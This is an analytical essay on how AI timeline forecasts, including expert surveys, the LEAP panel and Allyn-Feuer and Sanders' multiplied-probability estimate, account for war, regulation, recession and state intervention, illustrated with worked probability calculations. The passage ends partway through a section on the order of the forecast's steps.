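# How AI timeline forecasts account for war, regulation, recession and state intervention

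## What a timeline forecast is and where outside events enter it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually a version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters publish these estimates, and people who work on AI policy or AI safety use them to decide which projects still have time to produce results. Most forecasters start from technical trends, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks that the newest systems can finish. But the companies that build AI also need investors, imported chips and the tolerance of governments. A war, recession or law could slow or stop their progress (an interruption), and a state programme or investment surge could speed it up (a boost).

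Published estimates differ by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord compares two of them in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, had a central estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The two men disagree about the technology, and they were forecasting slightly different things. Readers also can't tell from the years alone whether either man considered the chance of a war over Taiwan.

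### Milestones, medians and tails

Milestones with similar names can differ widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets a much higher bar. It requires AI to actually do most human work for less than $25 an hour, with the necessary robots, chips and power plants in place.

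If every government banned AI from the workplace but left laboratories free to develop it, the survey's milestone could still arrive on time, but the one that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose could not. How much outside events can affect a forecast therefore depends heavily on how its milestone is defined.

Some milestones are narrower. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. (AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027.) A loss of chips would delay this milestone a lot, but a law on the sale of AI products would have little effect, because a company could reach it using AI only internally.

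Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. Ord works through the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project gives for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median, the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. He gives a 10% chance that it comes within about a year and another 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

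That late stretch, called the tail, is long because setbacks can add decades to a forecast, while good luck can remove only the few years between now and the median. Making the tail longer doesn't change the median. If Kokotajlo moved his last 24% from the 2040s to the 2090s, his median would still be 2030.

Some of the probability in the tail may reflect a scientific idea that nobody has had yet, and some may reflect a depression or a treaty, but readers can't tell which from the curve alone.

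### What "50% by 2032" leaves out

Take two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, who both publish "50% by 2032" for the same milestone. Anna means 50% if no war, ban or depression gets in the way. Ben has already weighed those in. Suppose both put the chance of a serious interruption before 2032 at 20%, and both think that after one the milestone would have only a 5% chance of arriving by 2032. The rule that connects their numbers is

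P(milestone) = P(milestone | no interruption) × P(no interruption) + P(milestone | interruption) × P(interruption)

where the upright bar means "given". Anna's true expectation is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 41%. For Ben the sum runs backwards: (0.50 − 0.05 × 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 61% if nothing interrupts. Ben thinks a good deal better of the technology than Anna does, and their identical headlines hide it.

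In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), a forecaster at the prediction site Metaculus, recommends that experts use this sum to find out what they believe. In the worked example, an expert's off-the-cuff forecast of 10% becomes 13% once the expert estimates how likely one related event is and how much it would change the forecast.

Anna's number is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated assumption is true. Ben's is an unconditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen with every possible interruption and boost weighed in. (No one weighs in every possible event, of course, so real unconditional forecasts are attempts at this.)

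Working forecasters do mix the two up. In August 2026 AI Futures Project conceded that it had not been very clear about whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually appear, or when they would appear if only technical limits held them back. Its supplementary notes implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but its members "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. It now makes technical-feasibility forecasts, a special case of the conditional kind, which assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The distribution that Ord discusses seems to predate this decision. If it does, readers can't tell how much of Kokotajlo's 24% reflects technical difficulty and how much reflects political obstacles.

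The calculation also depends on whether an event is exogenous or endogenous. An event is exogenous if its causes lie outside the process that the forecaster is modelling, as with a solar flare. It is endogenous if the process itself causes it, as when AI puts people out of work and voters demand a ban. The rule above still holds for endogenous events, but the chance of an interruption then depends on how fast AI is advancing. In discussing their own estimates, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they expect both war and regulation to become more likely in a world that is on its way to AGI.

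### Four places to put a war or a boom

A forecaster can address outside events in the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, the pooled answers of 1,714 researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The assumption is sensible because machine learning experts have no special knowledge of, for example, conflict in the Taiwan Strait. But no one can work out from the answers how respondents would have accounted for the events it excludes.

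The wording is also vague. A world war surely counts as a major disruption of science, but a licensing law for large AI models may or may not, and two respondents could easily have read it differently. Because the wording excludes only "negative" disruptions, respondents could also count on a crash programme to build AI while ignoring the possibility of an economic crash. The 2047 date is therefore conditional on the absence of some disruptions, but it is unclear exactly which ones.

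Another way is to estimate the chance of reaching the milestone in an undisturbed world and multiply it by the chance that the world stays undisturbed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to reach 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043. Five of the ten are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemic and depression. A derailment is an interruption long enough to push the milestone past the deadline. Those five probabilities multiply to about 38%, so in their forecast outside events lower the result from roughly 1.1% to 0.4%. An advantage of this method is that readers who think war less likely can change that one number and see how the result changes.

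The method estimates the probability of AGI by a single deadline, so it doesn't show whether AGI would arrive in 2045 or 2090 if an outside event derailed progress. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a yearly chance of interruption (a hazard rate) and some view of how long the delays last. The method also has no separate factor for events that speed up progress, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A forecaster can include such events only by raising one of the other estimates, such as the chance that industry builds enough chip factories.

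Outside events most naturally enter models based on computing power through the projected path of an input. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running AI, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method needs half the calculation for the same result, effective compute doubles. Once modellers have guessed how much effective compute a milestone requires, they can turn any path of spending into a date for that milestone.

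Suppose, for illustration, that the milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, that compute grows fourfold a year, and that better algorithms contribute a further factor of 2.5 a year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and the milestone is three years away. If a recession cuts compute growth to twofold a year, effective compute grows fivefold a year, and the wait becomes log 1,000 ÷ log 5, or about 4.3 years. This understates the delay, because researchers also use compute to discover better algorithms, so slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too.

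AI Futures Project has a full-scale model of this sort, whose inputs include projected compute and human labour. One way the model sets the requirement for an Automated Coder is by using the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The 2026 version of the model can also estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

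An input path can represent events that raise inputs as easily as events that lower them. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, says that its input series date from last December and that he now expects more spending on AI infrastructure than he did then. Forecasters can account for that change by raising the curve. The method handles events badly when they leave the input unchanged. For example, a law that banned certain training runs but let data centres keep running would not show up in the supply of compute.

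As a last resort, forecasters can change a model's output by hand, which is called a judgmental adjustment. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AGI company can do, only much faster and cheaper. Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028. His "all-things-considered" median, which also reflects influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics, was 2030. Jurkovic's median was 2027 from both models, and his all-things-considered median was 2028.

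The chart at the top of the same page shows forecasts that are conditional on no large-scale catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant supply chain disruption. Two people could therefore quote Lifland and Jurkovic correctly on the same milestone and give different dates, one citing the conditional date of 2027 and the other citing 2030, which is closer to an unconditional date.

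Adjusting a forecast by hand is attractive because the adjustment can cover anything, but it doesn't show the forecaster's reasons. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that he had lengthened his earlier forecast because of "unknown unknowns", by which he mainly meant limitations and mistakes in the model. Readers can't tell how much of the extra two or three years accounted for a war or a recession, and Lifland may not know either.

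### Which date a reader needs

Someone who is planning around AI needs the unconditional date. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence, and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI arrives sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If his one-in-five estimate had assumed an undisturbed world, and he saw a 25% chance of an interruption that ruled out arrival within the five years, the unconditional risk would be 15% and the book would keep 85%. This correction is small, but it grows for projects that take fifteen years, because interruptions have more time to happen.

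A planner would also want to know why AI was delayed, because a project that suits a world where AI took longer to build for technical reasons may be useless in one where a war delayed it. Ord points out that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, or unemployment may have reached double digits and changed what regulation voters will accept.

Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs a forecast that assumes no slowdown. Suppose a legislator hears that the median is 2040, but the forecaster chose that year largely because he expected her parliament to pass a strict law in 2029. If she concludes that there is no hurry and votes against the law, the forecast has helped to make itself false. AI Futures Project, which also publishes proposals for regulation, defends its move to technical-feasibility forecasts by saying they are more informative than trying to allow for various levels of slowdown.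 That seems right to me for the legislator, but only in the sense that she can supply the slowdown herself.

The drawback is that everyone else will read the technical-feasibility date as a prediction. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

When an event is endogenous, the chance of reaching a milestone given that the event does not happen can differ from the chance if the event were prevented. Suppose that in 50 of 100 possible worlds AI is moving fast and would reach the milestone by 2032 if left alone, while in the other 50 it is slow and would not. Alarmed governments stop it in 20 of the fast worlds and 5 of the slow ones, so the unconditional chance of the milestone by 2032 is 30%. If no government ever intervened, the chance would be 50%. But among the 75 worlds where governments happen not to intervene,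 only 30 reach the milestone, which is 40%, because fast progress is more likely to alarm governments and the worlds without intervention are therefore disproportionately slow ones.

The legislator wants the 50% figure. A forecaster who reads "given that there is no government slowdown" strictly should answer 40%, though many would probably say 50% without noticing the difference. The phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" fairly clearly refers to the 50% figure. The survey's clause about scientific activity continuing without disruption could be read either way.

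## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

### The no-disruption clause

The instruction to assume undisrupted science is older than Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg used an early version at a 2011 conference, asking for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) switched to the wording that later surveys copied, which rules out any "major negative disruption" of scientific activity.

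The newer wording excludes more scenarios. For example, a depression that emptied research budgets for ten years would surely be a major negative disruption of science, but not a global catastrophe in the usual sense.

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, including conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and 100 of the field's most cited authors, and 170 replied. They asked when respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

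The clause applied only to that question. Müller and Bostrom then told respondents to suppose that such a machine exists, and asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. They weren't told to leave wars or bans out of those thirty years. Adding thirty years to 2040 to predict superintelligence by 2070 therefore combines a forecast made under the clause with one made without it. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract gives the dates without the clause.

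Seven respondents answered "never" for the 50% date and 28 did for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Because the clause had already excluded disruption, those 28 people presumably doubted the technology itself. Including the "never" answers would barely change the 50% date. For the 90% date, though, the median of all 170 answers is at about the 60th percentile of the 142 that named a year, so it is probably later than 2075.

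### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads, put the same clause into its surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the group reminded readers that all its dates for high-level machine intelligence depend on the clause. AI Impacts uses Müller and Bostrom's term, "high-level machine intelligence", for a much harder milestone, which covers every task rather than most professions. Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 and the 2023 survey's date of 2047 therefore refer to different milestones.

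The group asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave this a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later than the milestone in the first question, although the two milestones sound almost the same. The automation question, as quoted in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), doesn't include the no-disruption clause.

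Most of the 69-year gap must have a cause other than the missing clause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A straight line between those points puts it at about 15% by 2047, the year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance. For interruptions alone to reduce 50% to 15%, respondents would have to see a 70% chance that something blocks the milestone before 2047. Few people are that pessimistic, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come close, with a combined 62% chance of derailment by 2043. People may simply picture harder cases when they think about occupations than when they think about tasks.

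Respondents received a third set of instructions for the survey's 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, and respondents were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This excludes commercial reluctance from the forecast but, at least on a literal reading, not the possibility of a war that wrecks the laboratories.

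Pooling the survey answers mixes forecasts that assume an undisturbed world with forecasts that don't. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this by combining answers about tasks and occupations into one summary, which gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The author sensibly recommends quoting two points like these, because a single median year hides the uncertainty.

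The newest results in the series came out in September 2026, from answers that researchers gave in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces them with the words "sooner than we thought". According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, there is now a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation by 2098.

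| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2116 (median answer) |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts has given both years for 2022. The 2016 figure for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the median answer was 100 years, and isn't a pooled forecast like the others.)

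If the 2024 questionnaire kept the clause, as the earlier ones did, the 2042 date again assumes no major disruption. The five-year change since 2023 would then not show whether researchers have become more worried about war or regulation, because they were told to ignore both.

The sample has other weaknesses. The response rate was 10%, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from.

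The answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared. In November 2026 four METR researchers, who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is even roughly right, researchers who answered today would probably give earlier dates.

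### A panel without the clause

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and superforecasters (generalists selected for their unusually accurate forecasting records). In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also be commercially available, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

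Nobody told the panellists to assume that science continues undisturbed, and outside events can affect whether a system meets the definition in several ways. A law against selling such a system would stop it from counting, even if it were running in a laboratory. A chip shortage could do the same by pushing the running cost above the limit. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

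The institute first asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked them when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming the panel does agree, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

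It would be natural to quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is the median only among futures in which AGI arrives this century. The unconditional chance of AGI by a given year is

P(AGI by year) = 0.80 × P(AGI by year | AGI before 2100)

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. The unconditional median is therefore the year at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, which is later than 2050, the year at the 50th percentile.

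| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The 62.5th percentile is halfway between the 50th and the 75th, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts it in 2057 or 2058. A more realistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens, would put it perhaps a year earlier. The institute's post gives no quartiles for superforecasters, but if their answers spread out after the median as the experts' do, their unconditional median is around 2054 or 2055.

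These results are rough because they combine group medians, and the person with the median probability is usually not the person with the median year. In an invented panel of three, one member gives a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 30% chance that it comes by 2050. Another gives 80% and 90%, and the last gives 40% and 50%. The group medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 72% and 20%, so the true median is 27%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's two figures before taking the median.

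The median expert could assign no more than the remaining 20% to outside events that delay AGI beyond 2100, such as a lasting ban or a war that ends the industry. That 20% covers every future in which most of the panel doesn't agree by 2100 that AGI exists, so it also includes the possibilities that the technology never gets good enough or that the panel keeps arguing about the definition.

Shorter interruptions are harder to detect, because someone who expects a war to delay AGI from 2045 to 2065 still answers "yes" for 2100 and names a later year. The period between 2050 and 2065 may include many such delays or none.

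Strictly speaking, the panellists were also predicting what other panellists will believe. Such questions are easy to misread, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its first report after an error involving this framing. The difference between predicting an event and predicting beliefs about it could matter for AGI, because experts may disagree for years after a system is built about whether it qualifies.

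### Why superforecasters might expect later dates

Superforecasters have a reputation for expecting slower AI progress than specialists do. One possible explanation is that superforecasters, who spend their time forecasting elections, wars and recessions, give more weight to non-technical causes of delay than AI researchers, who think mostly about algorithms. If so, the two groups could agree about the technology and still give very different dates.

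The explanation fits the professions well, but the evidence for it is limited. Some of the best comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks.

Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025.

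Wars, bans and other non-technical interruptions can't plausibly explain that difference. If the superforecasters had agreed with the experts about the technology and differed only about interruptions, they would have had to believe there was about a 73% chance (1 − 2.3 ÷ 8.6) that one would stop AI from solving these problems within three years, and nobody believed that. The superforecasters must have doubted that the technology would improve fast enough.

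The olympiad result doesn't settle the matter for AGI. Interruptions are much more likely over forty years than over three. AI also doesn't need anyone's permission to win a contest, whereas the tournament included a question on whether gross domestic product would ever exceed 115% of its previous record. To cause a jump like that, AI would have to satisfy regulators, find customers and withstand whatever else was happening to the economy. Superforecasters who expected a late date on that question could have had good non-technical reasons.

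### What written reasons can show

Participants' written reasons for their forecasts are the obvious place to look for these brakes. In the tournament, teams summarised the main arguments their members made, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. For LEAP, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of reasons to give a qualitative overview of why participants forecast fast or slow progress.

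An overview of panellists' stated reasons can show that they considered regulation or a chip shortage, but not how many years either added to their forecasts. Even a complete count of these reasons wouldn't show this, because a panellist may mention a Taiwan war in every answer and still give it only a 2% chance. Panellists are also rewarded for persuasion, which distorts the count further because a vivid war makes a better argument than a vague feeling that progress will be slow.

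Someone would also have to sort the reasons before counting them, which is difficult. "Current systems can't learn on the job" is a technical doubt, "hospitals will take twenty years to trust it" is about slow adoption, and "people will keep moving the goalposts" is about the definition of AGI. All three push the date back, but none is an interruption. "Chips will stay scarce" could count as an interruption if the writer means that China might blockade a chip factory, but not if they mean that factories are hard to build.

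Technical doubt is common, at least among researchers. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Someone who holds this view could forecast a late date for AGI without expecting a war to delay it.

In LEAP's 2026 survey, panellists answered a more direct question about which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's highlights post doesn't include the results. Such a question is better than reading free-form explanations because everyone considers the same factors. It still wouldn't show how much each factor changes the forecast unless panellists also attached probabilities to each one.

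### When the order reverses

The LEAP figures pose a more basic problem for the explanation, because superforecasters in LEAP expect AGI earlier than experts do, in 2047 rather than 2050. That gap is small compared with the experts' range of 2039 to 2065, so it is weak evidence by itself. But superforecasters also gave an earlier date for a purely technical milestone, when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median forecast was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

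Superforecasters have also changed their forecasts more than experts have. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that runs up to events comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters still expect slightly less impact, but the gap has halved.

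The abilities of new AI systems are a more likely explanation for such a large change within nine months than less worry about war and regulation. This suggests that at least part of the earlier gap came from doubts about the technology that have since faded. It isn't proof, partly because how much impact AI will have is a separate question from when it will arrive.

"Expert" may also mean different people in different studies. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and economists may well expect later dates than the people who build the systems. A gap between superforecasters and experts can shrink, vanish or reverse just because the organisers invite different experts.

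Question wording can also produce a gap between forecasts. AI Impacts' 2042 date is about feasibility, probably under an instruction to ignore disruptions. The superforecasters' 2047 date is about a product on sale, and it assumes that AGI comes this century. Superforecasters and AI researchers with identical beliefs would still give different years in answer to these two questions, so the five-year gap doesn't show that superforecasters are more cautious.

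The Cybernews poll shows how much the definition of AGI alone might change a forecast. It counted as AGI any system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small and online, and these figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, but the median respondent apparently expected AGI within about five years. LEAP's experts, using a far stricter definition, gave 2050. The different definitions could explain most of that gap without any appeal to war or recession.

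### How to divide the gap

No published study appears to measure how much each cause contributes to the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts. To do so, a study would give both groups the same milestone and deadline and ask each person for two probabilities, one for the world as it is and one for a world in which no war, new law, recession or supply crisis slows AI down. The instructions would have to list those events, because respondents could interpret "major negative disruption" in different ways.

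Suppose experts gave AGI by 2040 a 50% chance in a world without interruptions such as war or regulation and a 42% chance in the real world, while superforecasters gave 40% and 28%. The two groups' real-world forecasts differ by 14 percentage points. After allowing for interruptions, experts keep 84% of their original probability and superforecasters keep 70%. If the experts adopted the superforecasters' view of interruptions but kept their own view of the technology, their real-world forecast would fall from 42% to 35%, so disagreement about interruptions would account for 7 of the 14 points. If they adopted the superforecasters' view of the technology first, their forecast would fall to 33.6%, leaving 5.6 points for interruptions. Disagreement about interruptions would therefore explain 50% or 40% of the gap, depending on the order of the steps.

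A careful version would also vary the milestone, asking some people to forecast a laboratory system and others a product on sale. That would separate slow adoption from doubts about the technology. The organisers should assign the versions at random, as AI Impacts does with some of its questions, so that people don't adjust one answer to look consistent with another.

METR (2025) used parts of this design in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. When both groups have to assume the same technical result, their forecasts can't differ because they disagree about whether it will happen. Eighteen people are too few to measure a difference between groups, but the method would work with LEAP's hundreds of panellists.

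The institute has also used adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. These would be useful after the survey. If the results confirmed that superforecasters expect more interruptions than experts do, the two groups could discuss which ones, and the experts might have good reasons for expecting the AI industry to survive a recession.

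## A forecast that multiplies in the chance of derailment

Panellists who give reasons rarely say how much each one changed their forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders attached a probability to every step of their argument, so readers can see how they arrived at 0.4%. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting tournaments.

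They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and took their definition from its rules. Transformative AGI is AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". An AI that outthinks everyone but costs $10,000 an hour to run doesn't qualify. Sanders has said he considers such expensive AGI much more likely by 2043.

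### The ten factors

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry invents cheap, capable robots and builds them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
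| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Each probability is conditional on the success of the steps above it. The 46% for chips and power, for example, applies to a world that already has cheap robots and affordable AGI, where investors would be desperate to build factories. Without that condition, the two men would give a much lower number.

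The learning step is the least obvious. If someone invents AGI in 2038, only five years remain to teach it nearly every job, and Sanders doubts that it could learn them all in simulation. A program can master Go quickly because a computer can simulate the board perfectly and determine the winner immediately. But a robot swimming instructor would have to learn from real children, who give feedback slowly and must be kept safe while it learns.

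The running-cost step has the lowest probability and the most elaborate argument. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that matching a human brain takes 10^20 to 10^21 floating-point operations per second. They allow that early AGI might need far less or far more, and ask how likely it is that chips in 2043 could do the computation for $25 an hour.

### Where the derailment figures come from

They estimate a 40% chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 if the world is on its way to transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war delays transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment by war, so the table lists a 70% chance of avoiding it.

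The 40% is a forecast of a recognisable event, but the 75% is harder to judge because it depends on how many years a war would delay AGI and how close to the deadline AGI would otherwise arrive. Sanders gave some indication of the second when a reader asked about later dates. Without much thought, he guessed a 3% chance by 2053, against 0.4% by 2043. If the probability grows at a steady rate between those years, it rises by about 22% a year. Assuming the same growth just before 2043, a three-year delay would cut the chance of meeting the deadline by about 45%, and a 75% cut would take a delay of about seven years.

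So the war figure seems to assume that a severe war sets AGI back by roughly seven years. Sanders thought that losing Taiwan's chip factories alone would delay AGI by only a few years, with perhaps an even chance of pushing it past 2043. If a severe war also had a 50% chance of pushing AGI past 2043, instead of 75%, the war factor would be 80% and the final answer 0.46%.

The depression figure is calculated the same way. A chance of 0.5% a year, or one severe depression every two centuries, comes to about 10% over twenty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders halve this because they think half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline. One critic thought one in ten was a more realistic share, since scientific papers, patents and the size of AI models had shown no obvious slowdown after past financial crises. The critic conceded that a fall in capital spending could matter more once the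 best models become extremely expensive. Using one in ten would raise the factor from 95% to 99%, which barely changes the result.

For pandemics, they started with published risk estimates. They also assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would be better at stopping natural pandemics but more exposed to engineered ones.

The other two figures, a 30% chance of derailment by regulation and a 10% chance of AI-caused delay, are guesses, and the paper presents them that way. AI-caused delay could happen if, for example, a superintelligent but expensive AGI warned people to slow down because a catastrophe would harm it too. A reader objected that governments heeding the warning would just be regulation again. If the two factors do count the same event twice, removing the second raises the answer from 0.40% to 0.44%.

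The two guesses multiply to 63% and the three derived figures multiply to 60%, so almost half of the total allowance for derailment is not based on any calculation. The derived figures also contain guesses, because there is no historical record of how often a depression delays a technology that nobody has built.

### How little the derailments change

The paper invites readers to substitute their own numbers. Setting all five derailment factors to 100% gives only the 1.1% mentioned earlier. Leaving them at the paper's values and assuming instead that running costs will fall far enough gives 2.5%.

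| Change to the forecast | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Remove all five derailments | 1.1% |
| Assume only that AGI learns fast enough | 1.0% |
| Assume only that running costs fall below $25 an hour | 2.5% |

Reducing a probability from 100% to 0.4% takes about eight halvings, and the derailments account for fewer than one and a half of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI by 2043 is unlikely mainly because they doubt that the technology will be good and cheap enough by then. Their forecast therefore doesn't support the claim that war or regulation will probably stop AGI.

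The choice of milestone also matters more than the derailments. One commenter argued that the contest's real concern was the danger from advanced AI, and that an AI could be dangerous even if it cost far more than $25 an hour and had no robots. Removing those two steps raises the forecast to about 4%, and also removing the expansion of chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders kept to the contest's wording. He thought it would be silly to say that AI had automated all work if the chief executive were an AGI and everyone else still had to go to the office.

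### Why the derailment figures can't be borrowed

The 38% chance of avoiding derailment is based on the assumption that AGI would otherwise arrive only just in time for 2043. Someone who gives the technology an 80% chance of being ready by 2043 probably expects AGI well before then. If so, they can't simply multiply 80% by 38% to get a 30% chance of AGI by 2043.

Sanders explained this in reply to a critic. He and Allyn-Feuer think transformative AGI is very unlikely by 2043, so they expect that if it does come by then, it will come near the end of the period, when a short delay would be enough to push it past the deadline. The paper therefore advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower the derailment estimates.

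The cut should be large for a reader who expects AGI in 2028, because only a war in the five years before then matters. Spread evenly, a 40% chance of severe war over twenty years is about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. A war in that period would also have to delay AGI by about fifteen years to push it past 2043. If one severe war in five did so, the risk of derailment by war would be about 2%, compared with 30% in the paper.

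Readers can safely change the chance of war by itself, but if they make the technical steps much more likely, they should also revise the five derailment factors. An online calculator that only multiplies the ten inputs doesn't make this adjustment.

### Steps in time or steps in logic

Sanders posted the paper on an internet forum in 2023, and several readers suspected that the steps didn't fit together. The most careful objection was about their order. The paper gives the five technical steps about a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, so if they are completed by then, it will probably be just before the deadline. That would leave hardly any time for a war or pandemic to derail anything, yet the paper gives a 62% chance of derailment.

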